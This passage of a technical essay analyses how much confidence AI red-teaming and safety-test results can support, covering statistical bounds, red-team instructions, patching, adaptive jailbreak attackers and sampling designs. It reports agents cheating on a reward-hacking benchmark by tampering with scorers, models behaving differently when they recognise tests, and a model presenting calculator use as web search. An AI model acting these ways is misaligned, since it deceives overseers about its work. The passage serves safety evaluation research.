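where α is the true probability of success. Chouldechova and her co-authors describe two systems with the same α of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. For a clean result only the missed harms matter. The true rate can't exceed the bound on the judged rate divided by TPR, so if the judge catches only half of the harmful responses, 0.57% becomes 1.1%.

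None of this applies to a red team that only looks for examples of failure, as Chouldechova and her co-authors say themselves.

### What the red team's instructions change

Red-teamers usually receive instructions that affect which prompts they write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined each category of harm in detail, while others did not define harm at all.

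They then ran an experiment in which an AI model played the attacker. A language model rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automated procedure refined them against each of five target models. That gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged the responses.

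| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Detail in naming the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

Feffer and her co-authors varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so the experiment supports causal conclusions about those two properties. The effect of detail was uneven. On GLM-5.2, a large open model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm only in general terms, and about 5% of the time when they were more specific. The specific requests apparently triggered refusals, while the broad ones left the attacker free to find something that worked.

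The figures for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because nobody assigned those properties. The researchers identified them from the instructions afterwards, and whether a set had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from. The difference between 21.7% and 14.4% is therefore a difference between a few real exercises and a few others, which may have differed in many ways. The clustering problem applies here too, since the more than 20,000 attacks came from only five originals. The length effect is also less simple than the raw rates suggest, since short instructions did better than long ones after statistical adjustment for the other properties. The main patterns reappeared when a more capable commercial model served as the attacker, and again when it served as the target. No humans acted as attackers, so the size of the effect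 on human red teams is unknown.

Which property was responsible hardly matters to someone reading a clean result. The attacking model, the refinement procedure and the target models stayed the same, but changing the wording of the instructions, which reports often leave out, changed Q and moved the measured success rate by several percentage points. In the statistical model fitted by Feffer and co-authors, a typical change in the kind of harm moved the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

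The rates in the experiment were far from zero, but the same effect can determine whether a suite comes out clean. Suppose a red team succeeds in 1% of its attacks on a model when its instructions include examples, and that leaving the examples out reduces this by the same ratio as in the experiment, to 0.66%. With 300 independent attacks, the chance of a clean result rises from 5% to 14%. A company that tried several versions of the instructions and published the cleanest result could raise that chance further.

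A red team's instructions also limit which harms it can find. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for. A red team told to look for physical harm will send few prompts about psychological harm, so its clean result leaves real use involving psychological harm in π.

### Many runs of 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

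Gray Swan's researchers wrote the benchmark and keep its items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it better than a suite written by the model's own developer, judging by the questions in the second section. But Gray Swan still hand-picked the 25 scenarios it thought worth building, so a score on them applies only to those 25.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

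More runs would reduce part of this uncertainty. If a model cheats one time in ten in some scenario, five runs will miss the cheating 59% of the time, and fifty runs only 0.5% of the time. So repetition can reveal occasional cheating, but only in the scenarios that Gray Swan built.

Imagine that Gray Swan ran a model 1,000 times in each scenario and never saw it cheat. Treating the 25,000 runs as independent draws from all agent tasks would give a bound of 0.012%. But suppose the 25 scenarios were a random draw from some large collection of tasks. The model might always cheat in some tasks of that collection and never in the others, and then a thousand runs of one scenario tell us no more than a single run. The number that counts is 25, and the bound on the share of tasks in which the model cheats is

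$$1-0.05^{1/25} \approx 11\%,$$

which is more than 900 times as high. If scenarios in the same environment tended to succeed or fail together, the number could be as low as 11, with a bound of 24%. And if the model had cheated in one of 25 random scenarios, the bound would be about 18%, however many runs there were.

These figures assume randomly drawn scenarios. Gray Swan didn't draw its scenarios at random, so its suite can't support even the 11%. The tracker is still useful for comparing models on its own scenarios, since every model faces the same ones. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in 62.8% of runs, so it plainly has a problem on those tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have. But a buyer can't use Astra's 0.8% to work out how often it will cheat on the buyer's own tasks.

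Gray Swan's public competitions, where people attack models for prizes, are much larger. In one set of results covering 26 models, Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successful breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. But 4,508 people made those attempts, and only 1,179 of them broke a model. Because skill varied so much, the success rate depends heavily on who took part, and we would learn little about an attacker who didn't take part from another million attempts by the same people.

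## Allowing for patched models and attackers who adapt

The formula for a clean result assumes that the model is already fixed when the testers draw their prompts, and that later attacks come from the distribution they sampled. But when developers learn of a failure, they patch the model and run the test again, which makes the model depend on the test prompts. After the release, attackers try other prompts when their old ones stop working. Either change can void a guarantee, even one based on a random sample of real attacks.

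### Repeating a test after a patch

Suppose a company draws 299 attacks at random from all real attacks, and its model gives a harmful answer to 12 of them. At β = 5%, this bounds the violation probability V at 6.4%. The developers train the model to refuse those 12 prompts, run all 299 again and see no failures. Putting zero failures into the formula would give a bound of 1.0%.

To see why that figure is wrong, suppose the patch only refuses requests that match one of the 12 prompts word for word. The second test is certain to come out clean, but new attacks will almost never match those prompts, so V barely changes. Normally a model with a V above 1% has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, but with this patch the chance is 100% whatever V is, so the second test gives the company no information about V.

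Real patches usually achieve more than this, but how much more varies. *AutoRed* (2025) describes training Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on attacks written by a program. Attacks in the same style then succeeded much less often. On one outside set of attacks the success rate fell by 25.2%, and on another it hardly changed. A company that reran only the training prompts could not tell these outcomes apart. Rerunning them is still useful for checking whether an old failure has come back.

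The convex theorem accounted for the reuse of scenarios in the ten-road plan by counting the plan's ten variables. A patched neural network has billions of variables. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the theorem gives no guarantee until the number of prompts exceeds 8 billion. A tolerance of 1% requires about 800 billion prompts, which would take 25 years to run at a thousand per second.

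The theorem wouldn't apply even then, because the problem isn't convex. Averaging the weights of two networks that pass can produce one that fails. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and passes a test if an input of 1 produces an output of at least 1. The network passes when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1, but halfway between those settings u and v are 0, so the output is 0 and the network fails.

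Bounds based on observed complexity can do without convexity, but ordinary training breaks their conditions, since the order of the prompts affects the result and a prompt that the model already handles can still change its parameters. (Pick-to-Learn, a training method covered in the next section, avoids this problem.)

### Drawing fresh prompts in every round

A simpler remedy is to finish the patch, freeze the model, and draw new prompts at random. The new prompts had no influence on the model, so the formula for a fixed system applies again. If any produce failures, the developers can use those for the next patch, but then they need another fresh sample.

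The company also has to divide β among the rounds, because it will stop at the first clean one. Suppose every patch disappoints and V stays just above 1%. With 299 prompts per round, each round has a 5% chance of coming out clean by luck, and over ten rounds the chance that at least one does is about 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the company can allow each of the ten rounds a β of 0.5%. The number of clean prompts per round is then

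$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.005}{\ln 0.99} = 527.2,$$

so each round needs 528.

| Rounds planned | β per round | Clean prompts per round for ε = 1% | Total if every round is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 368 | 736 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 5,280 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 75,700 |

Planning for extra rounds adds few prompts to each one. A company that can't say in advance how many rounds it will need can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first, 1.25% in the second, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds 5%, and the tenth round needs 988 prompts.

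A model's V has to be well below 1% for it to pass such a round reliably. Even if V is 0.1%, the model has a 41% chance of failing at least once in 528 prompts. If it fails only once, another patch may be unnecessary, because one failure in 528 supports a bound of 1.4% at β = 0.5%, and the company can report that figure for the model as it stands. Any later change, including a patch for that failure, produces a different system that the bound doesn't cover.

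Fresh draws require a large stock of prompts that the developers haven't seen. MLCommons, an independent organisation that produces AI benchmarks, has one. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the organisation's safety benchmark, which has a practice set and a confidential official set of 12,000 prompts each, both drawn at random from the same pool, with more prompts in reserve. Developers can use the practice set to patch their models, while MLCommons grades the models on the official set. The official set would last for 22 rounds if each round used a new batch of 528 prompts.

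A bound from these prompts would apply to the pool, which three suppliers filled with equal numbers of prompts for each kind of hazard. The prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of AI safety, but not expert attackers. Sampling fresh prompts from the pool therefore removes the effect of the patch but doesn't make the pool more like real attacks.

### How models score on public and unseen prompts

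If developers tune their models on public suites, deliberately or not, the models should do better on those suites than on new prompts. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, warns of this, and Kaur wants independent bodies to hold prompt collections under controlled access. Several recent studies have measured the difference, but most of them also changed things other than whether the prompts were new.

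The largest gap between accuracy on public prompts and accuracy on new ones comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). The paper tested ten guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main AI model. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The smallest gap Young reports was 6.5 percentage points.

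Some of these gaps come from the mix of prompts. The public set contains 500 harmless prompts, which most guards rightly let through, while the new set contains ten. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear gap. Qwen3Guard-8B does show a gap on harmful prompts, catching about 90% of the public ones and no more than 36% of the new ones. However, the new prompts were disguised as research or business requests, which probably made them harder for any guard. Young accepts that the results can't prove the guards had trained on the public prompts.

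*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared safety scores from public tests with scores on newly generated prompts. Nine of the 14 models in its main table did worse on the new prompts.

| Model | Safety rate on public tests | Safety rate on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude-4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

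The new prompts again differ in more than novelty, because the selection procedure favoured prompts that were difficult and that separated strong models from weak ones. The public score also averages seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. Deniz and colleagues found almost no correlation between the public and new rankings (−0.016), but a clear correlation (0.67) once they left out the two language tests. Whatever the cause, Gemini 3's fall of 38 points shows that a model can score above 90% on the public tests and still fail often on other harmful prompts. *SDEval* (2025), which altered the items of public safety suites for models that handle images, also found that every model became less safe, and its authors suspect leaked test data.

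A cleaner comparison takes the public and private cases from the same source. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice, by publishing 30% of the cases and keeping 70% private. They also built two systems to memorise the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. This is a useful check because it shows that the comparison can detect memorisation. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern, but they released the public cases in June 2026 and ran their automated tests in May and June, so the models had little time to learn them.

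Two tests of ability rather than safety give similar results. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private scores and no sign that the public scores were inflated. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. Nearly every model did better on the public half, perhaps only because it was easier.

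There is good evidence that scores on public safety prompts can greatly overstate how safely a model responds to new prompts, but much less evidence about how much of this is due to tuning on the public prompts. AILuminate's practice and official sets could help settle this, because random selection makes them equally difficult on average. If the gap between scores on the two sets grew as developers used the practice set, it would be hard to explain by anything other than tuning.

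### When the attacks depend on the system

Fresh samples deal with patching only if the attacks themselves stay the same. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested one defence against injected instructions, which are commands hidden in text that an AI model reads. The defence stopped 94% of them when they came from a fixed suite, but 87% when attackers built their prompts to beat it, so the share that got through more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) saw the same adaptation in training at OpenAI, where an attacking model changed its strategies as the defending models improved.

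Researchers call a decision performative if it changes the data that it will meet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, counts adversarial attacks as an example. In place of a single deployment distribution P there is now a distribution $P_x$ for every possible system x. The violation probability needs two labels as well:

$$V_x(y) = P_x\{\delta : y \text{ fails on } \delta\}$$

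is how often system y fails on the attacks that people aim at system x. A company that replaces x with y has attacks on x in its records, and can use them to estimate $V_x(y)$. After the release, its users will experience $V_y(y)$.

In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) apply the scenario approach to this problem. They fix the current system x, draw N independent attacks from $P_x$, and compute the best system y that handles all of them. If the problem is convex and N is large enough for Campi and Garatti's theorem, $V_x(y)$ is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. This bound covers y only against attacks on the old system x.

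They then repeat the procedure. The company releases y, draws new attacks from $P_y$, computes the next system, and continues until the system stops changing. At that point, the system is the best response to the attacks that it provokes itself. Such a sequence could also go round in circles, for example if each of two filters drives attackers to the weakness of the other. Zhu and Han rule this out with a contraction condition. If φ(x) is the ideal redesign in response to attacks on x, they require

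$$\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \quad\text{with } K<1$$

for any two systems x and x′. With K = 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the final system, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. K is small when attackers react weakly to a change in the system, and grows as they react more strongly, so the method is least certain to settle down where adaptation is the biggest problem.

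With sampled attacks, the redesign only approximates φ. Zhu and Han's proof of convergence assumes that this error disappears as the sample grows, and they let N increase slowly from round to round. This assumption looks doubtful because the town's clearance time is the slowest of N sampled days. As N grows, it approaches the slowest possible day, not the time that exactly 1% of days exceed. In general, a system that must handle every sampled attack becomes more cautious as the sample grows and can end up far from the ideal system for a 1% tolerance. Letting the system fail on a suitable share of the sampled attacks might repair the proof, but it would need a different bound.

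### The guardrail experiment

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a simple guardrail for a language model. A neural network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the guardrail computes a weighted sum of them as the prompt's score. It classifies the prompt as harmless if the score is positive and malicious if it is negative. The optimiser chooses the smallest weights that give every sampled prompt a score with the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Attackers see the guardrail and alter their prompts, incurring a penalty that grows with the size of the alteration. The optimiser then draws new prompts and adjusts the weights.

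This problem is convex for a fixed sample, and it has far fewer variables than a neural network. If the list had 384 numbers, a common length, the theorem would require about 42,000 prompts per round for ε = 1% and β = 5%. Some set of weights must also classify all the prompts correctly, which gets harder as the sample grows.

Zhu and Han present their results as plots, which show the malicious prompts moving after the first round and the weights then approaching a stable value. They don't state how many prompts they used, how long the lists were, or how often the final guardrail failed. The attackers' formula, as printed, also pushes a malicious prompt's score further below zero, which makes the prompt easier to block. Suppose a malicious prompt scores −1.2 and an attacker can shift the score by 0.5. The formula gives −1.7, but an attacker trying to get past the guardrail would aim for −0.7,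 which is no longer far enough below zero to meet the requirement. If the experiment used the formula as printed, we can learn little from its convergence about attackers who try to evade the guardrail.

### A bound for the system after release

One of Zhu and Han's assumptions gives a bound on $V_y(y)$ that holds without waiting for the sequence to settle. They assume that there is a number L such that, for any systems x, x′ and y,

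$$\lvert V_x(y)-V_{x'}(y)\rvert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that a small change in the released system can change the failure rate only a little. Zhu and Han use it in their proof of convergence. Setting x′ = y turns it into a statement about the new system facing the attacks on itself. Since $V_x(y)$ is at most ε with confidence 1 − β,

$$V_y(y) \le V_x(y)+L\,\lVert y-x\rVert \le \varepsilon + L\,\lVert y-x\rVert$$

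with the same confidence. The added term plays the same part as the total variation distance ρ did for the town's records. (If the company knows how far attackers alter their prompts, but not how the probabilities change, a Wasserstein bound suits it better.)

Suppose that ε is 1% and that each unit of change in the guardrail raises the failure rate by at most two percentage points. An adjustment of a tenth of a unit then gives a bound of 1.2%, while a redesign of two units gives 5%. Drawing more attacks on the old system reduces ε but not the increase added for the change. A company could therefore keep its guarantee almost as strong by making small changes and sampling again after each one, though fixing a serious weakness may require a large change.

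### Whether anyone could measure L

A finite L may not exist. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) proved in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that when people know a decision rule exactly and change just enough to satisfy it, a slight change in the rule makes the distribution jump.

For example, suppose a filter blocks every prompt with a danger score above 0.50, and 10% of attackers can rewrite their prompts to score exactly 0.50. The company lowers the limit to 0.49. The new filter blocks all of these prompts in the company's records, so $V_x(y)$ is 0. After the release, the attackers aim for 0.49, and $V_y(y)$ is 10%. A change of 0.01 has raised the failure rate by ten points, so L must be at least 10. Lowering the limit by only 0.001 would have the same effect and require an L of at least 100. Smaller changes require even larger values, so no finite L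 is large enough.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If the attackers' aim is typically off by 0.05 in either direction, the new filter fails on 4.2% of the recorded attacks and 5.0% of the attacks after the release. The rise is now 0.8 percentage points, and L is about 0.8.

Their evidence that real people behave in this less exact way comes from outside AI. American credit scores showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Scores in New York's school exit exams did jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust them, but the jump disappeared after a 2012 grading reform. Attackers who can query a model as often as they like seem more like the teachers than the borrowers, because they find out at once whether a prompt works. A large L, or no L at all, is therefore more plausible for them.

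A company could still use an update to estimate a lower limit on L. It could collect random samples of attacks before and after the update, run both on the same frozen model, and divide the difference in failure rates by the size of the update. With failure rates near 2%, two samples of 299 would give a difference with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and reducing this to 0.2 would take about 10,000 attacks in each sample. But the bound needs an upper limit on L that holds for every possible update, including those that attackers react to much more strongly.

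Models trained to attack, such as the one Wallace and colleagues trained, could make the measurement easier, because a company can run them against many versions of a system before releasing any. But the estimate would then describe how the attacking model reacts, and human attackers might react faster or differently.

The company also has to decide how to measure the size of an update. For a filter with one limit, the obvious measure is the change in that limit. For a neural network, the distance between the old and new parameters is a poor measure, because a small change in the parameters can alter the model's behaviour a great deal and a large change can leave it the same.

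### When one attacker's discovery spreads

Attackers also learn from each other. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that researchers gathered from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets. When somebody posts a prompt that works, the distribution of attacks changes even though the system hasn't. The Lipschitz condition doesn't allow for this, because it permits the failure rate to change only if the system does.

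Suppose a bypass always works, but only one attack in 10,000 uses it. A random sample of 299 attacks has a 97% chance of missing it, and V is only 0.01%, so the company's 1% bound is true. Then someone posts the bypass, and soon 20% of attacks use it. V is now 20%, though nothing in the old sample indicated that it would rise.

The company can keep sampling after the release. If it samples weekly for a year with a total β of 5% and a tolerance of 1%, each sample needs 692 attacks, all of which must fail. But each bound applies only to the week of its sample, and a newly discovered bypass can spread before the next one. Suppose the share of attacks that use the bypass doubles every day and is 0.2% when the company takes its sample. The 692 attacks then have a 25% chance of missing it, and by the next sample about a quarter of all attacks will succeed.

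When attackers share what they find, the average success rate matters less than the chance that anyone succeeds. Suppose each attacker independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a bypass that everyone can use. Among 4,508 attackers, the number in the Gray Swan results, the chance that at least one discovers it is 98.9%. For this to be below 5%, each attacker's chance would have to be below about one in 88,000. Showing that each attacker's chance is that low at β = 5% would take about 263,000 independent red-team campaigns without a success.

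## Choosing scenarios so that a guarantee holds

No way of choosing scenarios can protect a company from attackers who change their methods after the test. But if the cases a system receives stay roughly the same, several procedures give a valid bound and still leave some choices to experts. The strictest procedure lets experts write the scenarios but not decide which ones to run. With the loosest, experts choose every test by hand, but this requires knowledge about the system that nobody has for a language model.

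### Drawing from a written pool

Experts write a pool of scenarios, or a program that generates them, and finalize it before a computer draws the tests at random. If a system passes 299 independent draws, we can say with 95% confidence (β = 5%) that it fails on at most 1% of the pool. Publishing the pool and the random number generator's seed beforehand lets others check that nobody replaced a hard scenario with an easier one.

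Sampling from a finite pool takes slightly fewer tests if the computer never draws the same scenario twice. For a fixed plan and a pool of 2,000 scenarios, 265 tests with no failures are enough for the 1% bound. If the planners can easily run all 2,000, they should, because that gives the exact failure rate on the pool.

Random drawing also removes the problem of near-copies, as long as the claim is about the pool. Suppose somebody wrote 520 prompts from 20 templates. Each random draw has the same probability of picking a prompt that defeats the model, however similar the prompts are, so the ordinary formula applies. The similarity still matters for claims about prompts outside the pool.

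The bound covers only scenarios in the pool, so it doesn't cover a blocked stairway that the experts forgot. How far a result from a pool carries over to real use is a separate question. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) investigated it in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random and had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each. Then they compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates in real ChatGPT use.

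If a kind of misbehaviour never appears in 100,000 draws, its rate on WildChat is at most 0.003%, but the real rate can be quite different. In 95% of the comparisons, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. WildChat contains little agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, and the errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with such work were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

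### Drawing from real traffic

A company with its own records can use recent traffic as the pool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

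Even this pool leaves out part of real use. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A bound from these draws applies only to the conversations in the pool.

The study includes a rare direct comparison between random and selected prompts. The selected ones are OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random prompts predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Both sets consist of real prompts, so the difference probably comes from the selection.

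Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, predictions from the random draws were on average no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For a model with tools, a scenario includes how the tools respond, so a randomly drawn prompt with unrealistic tools is still a draw from the wrong distribution.

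Real conversations have an advantage that the formulas don't reflect. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and handwritten tests are easier to recognise than real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

### Sampling each part of real use separately

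Simple random draws may include very few cases of a kind the company cares about. The company can instead divide real use into parts, called strata, draw at random within each, and combine the results, weighting each stratum by its share of real use. Experts set the boundaries and decide how many tests each stratum gets.

Suppose that 80% of a model's conversations are English chat, 15% are coding and 5% are in other languages. The company can afford 300 tests, and the model passes them all. Here are the bounds at β = 5% for two ways of dividing the tests:

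| Stratum | Share of use | Tests in proportion | Bound | Equal numbers of tests | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 80% | 240 | 1.2% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Coding | 15% | 45 | 6.4% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Other languages | 5% | 15 | 18% | 100 | 3.0% |
| All real use | 100% | 300 | 1.0% | 300 | 2.4% |

The last row is calculated from the probability of seeing no failures. If stratum h has violation probability $V_h$ and gets $n_h$ tests, that probability is the product of $(1-V_h)^{n_h}$ over the three strata. The overall bound is the largest weighted average of the $V_h$ for which the product is at least 5%. When the tests are in proportion to use, the worst case is an equal failure rate in every stratum, and the bound is the same as for 300 simple random draws. When each stratum gets the same number of tests, the worst case puts every failure in English chat. $V_h$ can then be as high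 as 2.95% there, and because English chat has a weight of 80%, the overall bound is 2.4%.

Running the same number of tests in each stratum therefore weakens the overall bound but gives a much tighter bound for the smallest stratum. A company that mainly wants the overall figure should sample in proportion to stratum size, but one that has promised a standard of safety to speakers of every language needs more tests in the small strata.

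If the model does fail, the weights matter even more. Suppose the equal samples produce 1, 2 and 10 failures. The raw failure rate is 13 in 300, or 4.3%, but the estimate for real use is

$$0.80\times1\%+0.15\times2\%+0.05\times10\%=1.6\%.$$

The company can get a safe upper limit by calculating the Clopper–Pearson bound in each stratum with a third of β and then taking the weighted average. The three bounds are 5.9%, 7.5% and 18.3%, and their weighted average is 6.8%. This limit is higher than necessary because it allows for bad luck in all three strata at once, but it is easy to compute and the guarantee holds.

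The company can update the estimate without running new tests when usage shifts, provided that the conversations within each stratum haven't changed. If other languages grow to 20% of use and English chat shrinks to 65%, the same test results give 2.95%. If the shares are wrong, the estimate will be wrong however many tests the company runs. Weighting also can't correct for hand-picking within a stratum, as when somebody writes ten prompts for each category of forbidden use.

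### Oversampling the dangerous cases

A random sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Experts who have some idea where such failures occur can give suspicious cases a higher chance of selection, as long as they record the chance for every case. They then weight each failure by one divided by its selection probability.

A company might have a log of a million conversations, of which a simple filter marks 10,000 as risky. The company tests each risky conversation with probability 1/2 and every other conversation with probability 1/200, which makes about 9,950 tests. To estimate the total number of failures in the log, it counts each failure on a risky conversation as 2 failures and each failure elsewhere as 200. This estimate is correct on average over repeated draws, even if the filter is bad, because a conversation that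 is 100 times less likely to be tested counts 100 times as much when it is.

Suppose the model fails on 50 of the risky conversations and on none of the others. The estimate is 100 failures in the million, or 0.01%. An ordinary random sample of the same size would contain about one such failure, which is too few to estimate the rate well or to study what went wrong.

The upper limit is less impressive, because the unmarked conversations could still contain up to about 600 failures. With that many, there would be a 5% chance of selecting none of them. An ordinary sample of 9,950 with one failure would give an upper limit of about 480 for the whole log. Oversampling improves the estimate where the experts expected failures, but more failures could go undetected where they didn't. Selecting a single failure from outside the marked group would also triple the estimate, from 100 to 300.

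The savings depend on how well the marker predicts failures. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. That could help reviewers decide what to read, but it would hardly reduce the number of tests needed. When failures are rare, a marker that doubles the failure rate saves at most 3% of the tests, even if they are divided between marked and unmarked conversations in the best possible way. A marker on 1% of conversations that raised the rate a thousandfold would save about 84%.

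Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could estimate rare risks by using this kind of skewed sampling and then correcting for the bias. Their published results use uniform draws.

### Discarding scenarios after seeing them

So far, the experts have made their choices before the draw, but sometimes they want to change the sample after seeing it. The town's planners might find that one freak blizzard determines the clearance time T, and that planning for it would cause false alarms all year. They may drop the blizzard if they make up for it with a larger sample.

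Specialists call this sampling-and-discarding. The planners draw N independent scenarios, remove a number s that they fixed in advance, and choose the best plan for the rest. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, give the condition under which the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. For a convex problem with d decision variables, it is

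$$\binom{s+d-1}{s}\sum_{i=0}^{s+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\;\le\;\beta .$$

With s = 0 this is Campi and Garatti's formula. Discarding scenarios adds terms to the sum, because the plan now fails on s scenarios in the sample. The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose those scenarios after seeing them all. For the clearance time, d is 1, and the factor is also 1 because the only way to lower T is to drop the slowest days. The formula is then the same as for a fixed plan that failed s times.

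| Slowest days discarded | Days needed for a 1% bound at β = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

Discarding one day requires 174 extra days of data, and each further discard requires somewhat fewer. For the ten-road plan, with ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, discarding one scenario raises N from 643 to 738, and discarding ten raises it to about 1,290.

*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) points out that any rule for choosing which scenarios to remove is acceptable. Finding the removals that improve the plan most would require checking a huge number of combinations. Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, use the same bound when they remove outliers from data. One of their methods is a greedy search, which repeatedly removes the scenario whose removal helps most and solves the problem again. *On the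 exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) proves a tighter bound for a scheme that removes scenarios in batches.

The final plan must fail on every discarded scenario. Picallo and Dörfler explain that if it copes with one, the planners should remove a different one instead. The planners must also count every removal. If they drop the slowest of 299 days without counting the removal, they will report a bound of 1.0% when the correct figure is 1.6%.

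### Letting the worst failures shape the design

Pick-to-Learn builds the design from the hard cases, whereas discarding lets planners ignore them. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a loop around any existing design method, including the training of a neural network.

Suppose a company has 2,000 attacks that it drew at random from all real attacks, and wants to train a filter to block them. It proceeds as follows:

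1. Start with any filter and an empty training list.
2. Run the filter on every attack that isn't on the list.
3. If the filter blocks them all, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the attack that it handles worst, according to a score fixed in advance.
5. Retrain the filter on the list alone, and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, the company counts the attacks on the list and uses that number, k, in the observed-complexity equation from the first section, in place of the number of scenarios that determined the plan. If the list has 30 attacks, the filter lets through at most 2.4% of real attacks at β = 5%. The company doesn't need a separate test set, whereas after ordinary patching it would have to draw fresh attacks for one.

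Ordinary training on all 2,000 attacks wouldn't give this bound, because attacks that the filter already blocks would still change the filter. Pick-to-Learn never trains on those attacks. It works with any design method, so the company can use its experts' handwritten attacks to build the starting filter and in every retraining. These don't count towards k as long as the experts wrote them without looking at the 2,000. The handwritten attacks may also improve the bound, because a better starting filter has less to learn from the pool.

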